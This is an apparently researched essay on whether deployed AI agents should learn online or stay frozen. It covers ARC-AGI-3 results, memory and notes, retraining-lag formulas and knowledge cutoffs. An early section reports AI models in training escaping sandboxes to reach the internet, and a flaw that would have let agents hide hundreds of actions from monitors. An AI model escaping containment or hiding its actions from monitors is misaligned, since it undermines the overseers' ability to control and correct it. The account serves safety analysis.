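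Mythos 5's mistake is a hazard of practising in simulations. Developers make test environments realistic so that the results are informative, but an agent that meets realistic fake companies in its tests can mistake a real company for another fake, especially when it has been told in its instructions that everything around it is simulated.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. The agent got as far as a public chatbot service, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Containment failed again, though detection was far quicker than in July.

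### Pauses and tighter controls

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and held back its largest planned training run for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter requirements caused significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run them. After the September incident, it paused training its most capable models again, and resumed on 1 October.

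Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training. Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, but told reporters that it made this decision independently of any security incidents.

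By November, OpenAI had changed its position on how to contain an agent. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models, and that frontier training should have no live internet access. OpenAI now combines isolation with monitoring and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, so that engineers can repair the weaknesses the models find.

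The monitoring needs the same scrutiny as the sandbox. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems they had carried out earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

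### Safety cases before training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed applying the idea before deployment. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

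The guidelines cover the training itself, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives the main recommendations:

- Developers should check training tasks for faults, avoid rewarding models for exploiting them, and track whether models recognise that they are being tested.
- They should use saved versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox and every service it can reach, then close the gaps.
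- They should keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter, and run live monitoring that can pause training automatically and call a person.

A safety case is harder to make for training than for a frozen product because the weights change throughout the run, so the argument has to cover versions of the model that don't exist yet. A sandbox that contains the model at the start of a run may not contain it after a week of training to attack software. Testing with successive saved versions reduces this problem, and live monitoring covers some of the time between tests. The argument also depends on facts that the developer can get wrong. Anthropic, for example, mistakenly believed that its test environment had no internet connection.

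OpenAI's guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment. In a later proposal, described by InfoCom, the company suggests that developers demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass an agreed level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce this or what role governments would have.

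### Would live exploration have been safer?

The incidents show that moving exploration into a sandbox does not by itself contain the danger. They are weaker evidence of how often a typical agent would escape, because the worst cases involved models that had instructions to attack computer systems, lacked the safeguards of released products and, in OpenAI's tests, often faced impossible tasks. A repair agent practising on simulated washing machines has much less reason to try to escape.

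These cases also provide no comparison with exploration in live use. An agent that explores on customers' systems starts with access that the agents in July had to break in to get, and the developer can't wipe those systems clean afterwards. But live products have safeguards that OpenAI's test environment lacked, and the hundredfold difference in OpenAI's later test suggests that these can matter a great deal. A sandboxed agent without them could be more dangerous than a live agent with them, so a developer who moves exploration in-house should use the same safeguards there.

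Tighter containment also limits what the agent can learn. An agent that trains without live internet access can practise on saved copies of websites, but it can't learn how a real company answers an email or how a website changes after thousands of agents start using it. The developer has to get that knowledge from staged trials and logs, or leave the agent to work it out during deployment.

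## What a frozen agent can still learn while it runs

The fifth premise is that in-context learning, with the weights fixed, is enough to handle whatever is new in a particular job. This is easy to believe for facts, such as which valve a customer's machine has, but much more contentious for new skills and ideas.

### How behaviour changes when the weights don't

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its context window can hold the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier text and the results of its actions. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and windows of more than a million tokens are emerging.

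An agent with fixed weights can still learn from its own trials if it has somewhere to keep the results. Suppose the repair agent's context includes a tally of how often each of the ten procedures has worked, and its weights encode a fixed rule to use the procedure with the best record but also try those with few trials. On the first few requests the tally is nearly empty, so the agent tries everything. By request 10,000 it uses the neglected procedure almost every time, although its weights haven't changed. Bandit algorithms such as UCB2 also learn this way, by updating a table of results while their code stays the same.

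The tally consists of only 20 numbers, an attempt count and a success count for each of the 10 procedures, however many requests come in. If the best procedure depends on which of 50 makes and 20 kinds of fault is involved, the tally grows to 20,000 numbers. The agent can keep these in a file and look up only the 20 for the current make and fault. But some of what a technician learns doesn't fit in a table, such as how to recognise a failing pump by its sound.

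When a session ends, the model loses everything in its context. Developers therefore give agents several kinds of storage outside the model, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes:

- The agent writes short notes about a user or project, and the software adds them to the context at the start of each new session.
- A search system finds relevant passages in a larger store of documents and adds them to the context. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation.
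- Folders of "skills" hold instructions and other resources for particular kinds of task, and the agent opens one only when it needs it.
- If the context fills up during a long job, a step called compaction replaces the older material with a summary. This can reduce hours of work to a few thousand tokens.

When a session ends, the agent loses anything it learned but didn't store. Suppose it spends an hour finding out that a certain noise means a kinked hose. It can save that conclusion in a note, but in the next session it won't know which other explanations it ruled out unless it recorded those too.

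### Training a model to explore in context

A tally is useful only to an agent that knows how to use it. A developer can teach this by training the agent on many tasks with different answers. Suppose the developer simulates thousands of repair firms, each with two procedures. One procedure fixes 90% of machines and the other fixes 50%, and which one is better varies randomly between firms. The agent handles 100 requests at each firm, with all its earlier results in the context, and the training algorithm rewards it for the total number of machines it fixes.

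An agent that always uses the same procedure fixes 70 machines per firm on average. An agent that tries each procedure five times and then uses whichever did better fixes about 85. Training therefore favours the second behaviour, even without a curiosity drive. This works only because the agent is rewarded for the total number of machines it fixes. If the algorithm rewarded each request separately, an early trial would get no credit for the later repairs it made possible. After training, the developer can freeze the weights, and the agent will still explore at a new firm that resembles the simulated ones.

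Early language models did not explore well without such training. In *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave models a prompt containing a description of a bandit problem and the history of choices and rewards, then had them choose the next arm. Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when the prompt told it to reason step by step and included a summary of past results prepared by separate code. The models in that study are now several generations old.

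Another approach, algorithm distillation, trains a network to predict the actions in recordings of another agent's entire learning process. Researchers hope the network will learn the process of improving and carry it out in its activations while its weights stay fixed. Byrnes has read three papers on this and thinks the idea doesn't really work. He compares the network to someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss and then beats it in two, having learned how to beat the boss but not how to learn. He suggests ending the recordings before the recorded agent has finished improving, to see whether the network goes on to surpass it. He found no example of this in the papers.

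One of Byrnes's readers pointed to OmniRL (2025), which trains on randomly generated tasks and then adapts to unfamiliar ones in its context. It handles only tasks with a limited set of separate actions, and it did not beat a good conventional algorithm trained on each task. Another reader trained a small network to imitate a bandit algorithm over 50 choices and found that it was still learning at choice 100. The task is very simple, but this is the kind of continued learning that Byrnes asks for.

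### ARC-AGI-3

A harder test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for tests that the organisers run, and 55 private games for a competition.

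Every game can be solved by at least one person. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen the game before.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, then

level score = min(1, (h/a)²).

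An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight. Only actions in the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. An agent could total 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest, so the total isn't the percentage of games solved.

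The published descriptions of the baseline differ. At the launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described it as the second-best of ten first-time players, whereas in September ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median among players who completed the level. Scores from different months may not be strictly comparable, but a change of baseline is unlikely to explain more than a small part of the rise since March:

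| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The score for Claude Opus 4.6 is ARC Prize's revised figure from April. The best score originally published was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The latest Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one score per model, which appears to be the Provider Adapter score where there is one.

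Cheaper models score much lower. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 2.8%, although it scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test with static puzzles. A company that uses a cheap model for a million repair requests may therefore get little of the in-context exploration the strongest models can do.

### Why two scores for the same model differ so much

The harness is the software that connects the model to the game. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness in July discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the history once it exceeded 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the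 game again at every step.

The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction for long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with this harness. News reports widely compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, but that comparison mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of a better memory. TNW made the same comparison and corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

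The difference between the harnesses is still useful evidence about memory, because both use the same weights. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and turned on compaction, and it wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games. An agent that scores badly with a poor memory may therefore need better software rather than new weights.

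A harness can also contain knowledge of the game, which would make the result much less informative. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepts general settings that are available to every customer but not harnesses made for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He acknowledges that using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less even.

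Astra learned without weight updates by taking notes. It invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. In a separate test where it could also run code, it built its own tools. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. In the Provider Adapter tests at the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

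It is unclear how general this ability is. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where it improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 did well on a Witness puzzle with common mechanics but scored below Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. The creator of Witness thinks this pattern is consistent with training on this genre of puzzle, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

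*Explore Before You Solve* (2026) raises another problem, claiming that simple strategies can reach all 25 public games without intelligent exploration. This is a reason to rely on the semi-private scores, shown in the table above.

If training on similar puzzles did help, that would be a success for developer-controlled retraining. But it would mean that the agent copes best with the kinds of new situations its developer expected.

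### From ten-minute games to months of work

Human testers attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, or about ten minutes each. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike the open-ended real world. A repair agent may not find out for a month whether a repair has lasted, and by then the manufacturer may have changed the pump.

A long job also produces far more text than a model can read at once. An agent that does ten tasks a day, at 500,000 tokens each, produces 100 million tokens in 20 working days. A context window of one million tokens holds 1% of that. The rest has to be kept in notes, summaries or files that the agent can search.

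Repeated summaries lose information. If each one keeps 99% of the details that will matter later, only 37% of the details from the start are left after 100 rounds. Keeping the original records on disk avoids this, but then the agent has to realise there is something to look for.

Giving the model tools to search its records seems to help. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition with a method that stores everything the model saw and did, and lets it search that history with code. Recursive language models apply a similar idea to long documents. The model gets the text as a variable in a programming environment, searches it, and calls copies of itself to read selected parts. This improved results even when the whole text fit in the context window, although it took several times as long.

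Evidence from longer tests is more anecdotal. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has completed Pokémon FireRed, which takes most people more than 20 hours. This suggests it can keep track of a long task, but the game came out in 2004 and there are many guides to it online. GPT-5.6 Sol also beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after its training data ended. However, that game is a sequel, and a single challenge is a short task.

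A better test would run the same frozen model in one job for several months, once with its accumulated notes and once without. To replace weight updates, the notes would have to keep improving the model's work in the later months. If the improvement levelled off after a week, the notes would mainly be supplying the kind of background information a new employee needs.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment which suggests that a model learning from context can lose what it learned earlier as it learns something new. Researchers taught models Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few written resources, one after the other in context. A standard model lost much of its ability in the first language after learning the second. A version that also updated some of its weights as it read, at three different speeds, kept nearly all of that ability. The models were small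 by current standards, so the largest ones may do better.

### The linear algebra thought experiment

Byrnes thinks a frozen model faces a deeper problem than running out of space. Suppose a developer removes every trace of linear algebra from the training data, trains a language model on the rest, and then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model can't answer tricky questions that the textbooks don't answer directly, or develop the subject further.

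His argument depends on how a language model produces text. For each new token, it carries out a forward pass, in which a fixed series of layers processes the context. Each layer works on the output of the one before. The model adds the new token to the context and starts again at the first layer, with the same weights. The argument then has five premises:

1. The concepts of linear algebra depend on one another. A typical sentence in a textbook connects two of them, and makes no sense to a reader who knows neither.
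2. A learner has to acquire many of these concepts in order. Nobody can make much progress on eigenvectors, for instance, before understanding matrix multiplication.
3. A single forward pass allows only a limited number of steps in sequence, because the number of layers is fixed. The model can process many pages in parallel, but this doesn't help when one step has to follow another.
4. The weights are the same at every pass, so the model always comes to the textbook as a beginner. It has to build up its understanding within a single pass, before it can write even one useful token.
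5. The model's own notes don't change this, because they are just more text that the next pass has to understand from the beginning.

A human student might need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, so a sentence that meant nothing to her at first could later become clear. Byrnes thinks that if she sent her notes back in time to herself before the course, they wouldn't help much, because her earlier self would still have to spend the weeks learning.

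Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote. He cites indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data each year. He also reports that language models struggle with private codebases full of unusual, interconnected details. He does not count success on tasks that take a skilled programmer eight hours as evidence against his view, because he believes somebody with a model's background could do them without learning anything new. A model may have been trained on two billion lines of code, which would take a person about 100 years to read day and night.

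The main reply came from a reader who accepts that current models would fail but thinks later ones might succeed. He agrees that a forward pass has limited depth but rejects the fifth premise. When the model writes a token, the result of its last layer goes back to the first layer of the next pass, so by writing a long chain of text it can carry out far more steps in sequence than it can in one pass. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to its own early layers, and build on that explanation to learn the next concept. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations, and to notice when one isn't working and try another.

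Byrnes answered that the textbooks already contain good explanations, and the model's notes only make the textbook longer. He doesn't think any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model that has never seen linear algebra. Other readers were divided. One found this convincing and expected that fitting so much learning into so few steps would be very inefficient. Another pointed out that each pass reduces a rich internal state to a single token, so most of what the model computed never reaches the next pass directly.

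The disagreement is about how much a good explanation can shorten the work of understanding. Suppose one pass allows 100 sequential steps, and eigenvectors depend on ten concepts that each take 20 steps to understand from the textbook. The total is 200 steps, which is too many. If the model can write notes that reduce each concept to eight steps, the total falls to 80, which fits in one pass. If the best possible notes only reduce each concept to 15 steps, the total is 150, which is still over the limit.

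These invented numbers also illustrate what happens if the reader is right. With eight steps per concept, the model can manage 12 concepts before it runs out of steps. If the developer trains the next version on those notes until it knows the 12 concepts well, it no longer has to rebuild them in every pass and can start on the next 12. Frozen deployment could then make progress in stages, even if no single release could go very far. Byrnes doubts this too. He believes a closed system of language models can't invent useful new concepts and get them into its own weights, although when a reader questioned this, he declined to argue and said time would tell.

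ARC-AGI-3 doesn't settle the question. Astra's notes carried new rules from one pass to the next, which is some evidence that written results can be useful starting points. But the games rely only on basic knowledge that people already have, so their rules are mostly new combinations of familiar ideas. OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, doesn't settle it either, because a proof can be new without needing new concepts. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

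A developer could run a version of Byrnes's experiment on a small model, or with a narrower subject that is easier to remove from the data. Success would be strong evidence against his prediction, but failure would be harder to interpret because a larger model with better training might still succeed.

### Can notes replace weight updates?

Many jobs don't require inventing a new field, and *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the agent writes brief memories, which stay in its context permanently, and detailed documentation, which it can look up. A memory might record that a company prefers German, or where it keeps its manuals.

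The post gives the example of an agent with a context window of one million tokens. The agent reserves half for its current task, leaving 500,000 tokens for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens, the space lasts 50 days. If it adds only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space lasts 500 days. Each new model the developer releases inherits the memories and compresses them. The post acknowledges that the figures are made up, but a small daily allowance seems plausible, since most people don't memorise thousands of words a day at work either.

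Writing good memories is difficult because the agent has to predict what information a fresh copy of itself will lack. Some models also use irrelevant memories. According to the post, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, keeps bringing up notes unrelated to the conversation. The post proposes training models directly to write and use memories. One copy of the model does a task and writes notes, other copies attempt further tasks with those notes, and the reward depends on how well all the copies do, minus a penalty for length. Most of the further tasks would be similar to the first, but about a tenth would be quite different, to teach the model when to ignore its notes. The post presents this as a sketch and reports no test of it.

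A reader made a similar suggestion to Byrnes, which was to give the model a database that it could keep adding to. Byrnes replied with the example of a man from 30,000 BC who has the contents of 1,000 textbooks and has to invent a cheaper laser scanner. The man could look up a safety limit for pulsed lasers, but he wouldn't know what a laser was. The reader objected that language models already understand far more than this man does. That is true of most existing subjects, so notes can work well for a repair firm, where the agent already understands pumps and only needs to know which ones the firm stocks.

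Notes are therefore a good substitute for weight updates when the missing knowledge is a fact, a preference or a procedure that the agent can follow after reading it. They work less well for skills that take practice, and may not work at all for new concepts. Notes also weaken the case for freezing somewhat, because an agent's behaviour can drift as they accumulate.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* accepts that real gains in intelligence would come only with the next generation of models. One reader of the post recommended publishing notes and documentation online so that they enter the training data of later models. This can take a while. He had published a lot of his own work this way, and could expect Claude Opus 4.6 to know only what he had written up to May 2025.

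## The cost of waiting for the next retraining

Notes and searches give a frozen agent some recent information, but its weights still reflect the world as of its data cutoff, the date of its newest training data. The sixth premise is that this delay is tolerable. How much harm the delay does depends on how fast the world changes, how often the developer retrains and how much worse outdated knowledge makes the agent's decisions.

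### How often the agent is out of date

Suppose a developer sets data cutoffs a time L apart and releases each new version a time d after its cutoff. A change that happens just after a cutoff waits L for the next cutoff and then d for the release, so the retraining lag can be as long as L + d. The lag is only d for a change just before a cutoff, and L/2 + d on average.

Now suppose changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance that nothing changes during a period t is e^(−λt). A version's knowledge is d old on the day of its release and L + d old when its successor arrives. Averaging over that span gives the share of time in which at least one change has happened that the agent doesn't know about:

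1 − e^(−λd) × (1 − e^(−λL))/(λL).

When this share is small, it is about λ(L/2 + d), the rate of change times the average lag. With d = 0, it matches a result that Cho and Garcia-Molina derived in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* for search engines, which keep copies of web pages and have to revisit the originals.

In the repair example, suppose a different procedure becomes the best one four times a year, on average. The formula gives:

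| Time between cutoffs (L) | Cutoff to release (d) | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 150 days | 75 days | 78% |
| 60 days | 30 days | 47% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 39% |
| 60 days | 15 days | 38% |
| 7 days | 2 days | 6% |
| 1 day | 6 hours | 0.8% |

Starting from the two-month schedule, halving L helps about as much as halving d, because either one takes 15 days off the average lag. But with a release delay d of 30 days, the agent is out of date at least 28% of the time, however often the developer retrains.

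Regular releases also help. If cutoffs came at random times but still averaged 60 days apart, the model would be out of date 57% of the time instead of 47%. A developer who knows when changes are coming can do better than the formula predicts. If manufacturers brought out new machines on four known dates a year, the company could set a cutoff just after each one. Its model would be out of date 33% of the time with four retrainings a year, instead of 47% with six.

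### When an online agent does better

If the previously preferred procedure succeeds ten percentage points less often than the new best one after each change, an agent that is out of date 47% of the time loses 4.7 percentage points on average, or 47,000 successful repairs per million. With daily retraining, it loses about 800 per million.

An online agent avoids the lag but has to keep experimenting. Suppose it picks a procedure at random on 5% of requests. A random pick succeeds 73% of the time, against 90% for the best procedure, so these trials lower its overall success rate by 0.05 × 17, or 0.85 percentage points. If the frozen agent's developer runs the necessary trials in a workshop, the two agents succeed equally often when the frozen one is out of date 8.5% of the time, which corresponds to an average lag of about eight days.

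This comparison favors the online agent too much because it ignores the time the agent needs to detect a change. If the million requests arrive evenly over a year, there are about 2,740 a day, and each procedure gets about 14 random trials a day. Collecting 100 trials of each therefore takes about a week. This means the online agent is also out of date nearly 8% of the time, which brings its total loss to about 1.6 points. Experimenting less would save trials but lengthen the delay, and 5% is close to the best compromise. The frozen agent now breaks even at an average lag of about 16 days, for instance with a cutoff every 16 days and a release eight days after each cutoff.

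All this assumes that the new data reveal the change. If the log contains only the favourite procedure, the developer can't tell from it that another has become better. The developer could run the random trials on customers' machines instead of in a workshop. But then the frozen agent incurs losses from both the trials and the lag, so it can't do better than an online agent that runs the same trials.

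Slow results delay learning for both kinds of agent. If it takes 30 days to find out whether a repair has lasted, an online agent that learns only from those results is out of date at least 28% of the time, compared with 29% for a frozen agent retrained daily. Online learning has its largest advantage when feedback arrives within minutes.

Retraining also costs money. As *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) points out, the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and the model's future performance. Suppose each retraining costs K, and let S be the yearly loss that each extra year of average lag would add. If lags are short, the total cost is lowest when

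L = √(2K/S).

With a million requests and four changes a year, a loss of ten percentage points per change and a cost of $100 for each failed repair, S is $40 million. If each retraining costs $100,000, the company should retrain about every 26 days. If retraining cost four times as much, the interval would double.

Many changes affect only a few requests, so *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) measures the loss from an out-of-date model by how much it affects the queries users actually send. If only 2% of customers own the affected machine, the agent is out of date just as often as if every customer owned one, but the loss is 50 times smaller.

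### Advertising and recommendation

Companies that predict clicks have studied stale models for longer than developers of language models have, because their users' interests can change within minutes. An early study, *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014), found that better handling of data freshness improved predictions slightly, but much less than choosing the right input features did.

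*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommendation system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The system keeps training while it serves users, and regularly copies its new parameters to the servers that answer requests. To see how often it should copy them, the researchers ran a simulation on a public dataset with seven days of advertising clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then replayed the last two with updates at different intervals.

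They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC without updates |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% |

Updating every five hours added 0.24 points. Cutting the interval to one hour added another 0.12, and cutting it to 30 minutes added only 0.02 more. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from updates that a developer could make several times a day.

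A live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models found a much larger effect. Online training improved AUC by 14–18% over batch training on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues don't say how often the batch model was retrained, so we can't tell whether more frequent batch retraining would have closed the gap. Still, the small differences in the simulation may not hold for real products.

ByteDance sends new data about individual users and items to the servers every minute or so, but updates the model's shared neural network only once a day, because that part changes slowly. A language-model agent could similarly combine a store of current facts that changes by the minute with weights that change rarely. The facts that people ask language models about change much faster than the patterns of language, which Liu and colleagues contrast with recommendation and say barely develop over centuries.

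### Cutoffs of current language models

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff for each language model. The cutoffs below come from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The release date for Fable 5.1 comes from its documentation, and the others come from systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*, a wiki page that cites Anthropic's system cards, and from the model directory LLM Reference. Where the developer gives only a month for the cutoff, the gap between cutoff and release is counted from the end of that month, so the true gap could be up to 30 days longer.

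| Model | Stated cutoff | Release (2026) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | 17 February | 170 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 16 April | 75 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 28 May | 117 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June | 129 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September | 63 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September | 126 days |

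A new release doesn't always bring newer knowledge. Anthropic released three of these models between April and June, all with a January cutoff, and Fable 5.2 has the same June cutoff as Fable 5.1. L in the formula is therefore the time between cutoffs, about five months for these Claude models, rather than the much shorter time between releases. A repair company that relied only on the weights of such a model would be out of date about 78% of the time, close to the top row of the earlier table.

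A model's stated cutoff date is only a rough guide to what information it has. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information about events up to a few months after that date. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated events, found that stated and measured cutoffs differed by months to years, and that a single model could have several partial cutoffs. Models also may not recall information that was in their training data. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests whether models can spot false citations, found that this gap between training data and recall mattered as much as the cutoff.

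### What happens to accuracy after the cutoff

Several studies of earlier models found large drops in accuracy. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy at checking claims fell from 70% on older claims to 49% on those that appeared after its training. *TiEBe* (2025) found a similar drop on questions about world events, although most models also refused to answer more often, which is safer than giving an outdated answer.

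Part of such a drop may reflect memorization rather than change in the world, since a model can do better on old questions because it saw the answers in training. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026) had agents repair crashes in the Linux kernel. Their repairs nearly matched the developers' own fixes more often when those fixes dated from before the model's cutoff, which suggests some memory of the solutions.

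The measured drop in accuracy also depends on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on scientific papers published over 26 months. Accuracy fell after the cutoff when the models had to fill in missing words from the papers, but not when another language model had written the questions. In other tests, having a language model rephrase the questions removed the drop. So a model whose accuracy falls after the cutoff hasn't necessarily become worse at its work, and its facts may be out of date even if its accuracy holds steady.

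Questions whose correct answer has changed are a better test. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 such questions about German law with the help of a language model, and legal experts checked them. In one, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination. The law required a signed letter until January 2025, when email became sufficient.

Without any sources, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions. This figure overstates its knowledge, because many questions had only two possible answers. Its legal reasoning was never fully correct, and it never declined to answer. A lawyer who relied on it would have received superseded law without warning.

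### How far searching repairs the problem

Retrieval improved these results, but how much depended on the source of the text. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 47% of the questions with ordinary web search and 83% with a curated collection of statutes. For the curated version, Prior and colleagues extracted the date of the case from the question and gave the model only the provisions in force on that date. The reasoning was still fully correct on only about half the questions.

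Newer models do better with simpler facts. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, answered 23% of open questions correctly without search and 94% with OpenAI's web search. Six configurations of open-weight models scored 86% to 95% when they could search a fixed set of results. These scores exclude questions the models declined to answer.

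The remaining errors often came from superficial reading. On 8 August 2026, the researchers asked Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results, confirmed the false claim and cited an old article on PayPal's website. Across all questions, Luna answered without opening a page 54% of the time. In the tests with fixed results, 6.4% of answers based only on extracts in the search results were outdated, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened.

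A model can also accept an outdated claim when the correct page is in its prompt, an error that better search would not fix. Walters and colleagues gave three open-weight models a false statement that a player was still at his former club and asked whether it was accurate. With the player's up-to-date Wikipedia page in the prompt, one model accepted the statement once in 50 cases and another never did, but the smallest, Qwen3-8B, accepted it in 8 of 49. In a separate test, the researchers gave the models a similar false statement, asked for the player's current club and examined which answer Qwen3-8B favored at each layer. When it failed, it had favored the new club in some of the later layers but favored the old one by the last.

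High accuracy can also make the remaining errors more dangerous. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots answered 88% of questions about emerging news correctly, and that the best reached about 95%. It also notes that people are more likely to rely on a system that fails 5% of the time than on one that fails 30%, so they may check the more accurate system's answers less.

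In the formula, retrieval reduces the loss from each outdated decision without changing the age of the weights. Suppose the repair agent can look up manufacturers' bulletins, and this corrects nine in ten of its outdated decisions. On the two-month schedule, its loss falls from 4.7 points to about 0.5, well below the online agent's 1.6. Good retrieval can therefore reduce loss more than a much faster retraining schedule.

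But this works only if somebody has written the change down. If the best procedure changes because of a bad batch of pumps that the manufacturer hasn't noticed, there will be no bulletin about it. The company has to discover the change from repair results, then either add it to the agent's notes or retrain the agent.

### Retraining every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains models on its customers' reactions several times a day. Its accounts are the most detailed public description of an approach between online learning and infrequent releases, but its own staff wrote them, and nobody outside the company has repeated the measurements.

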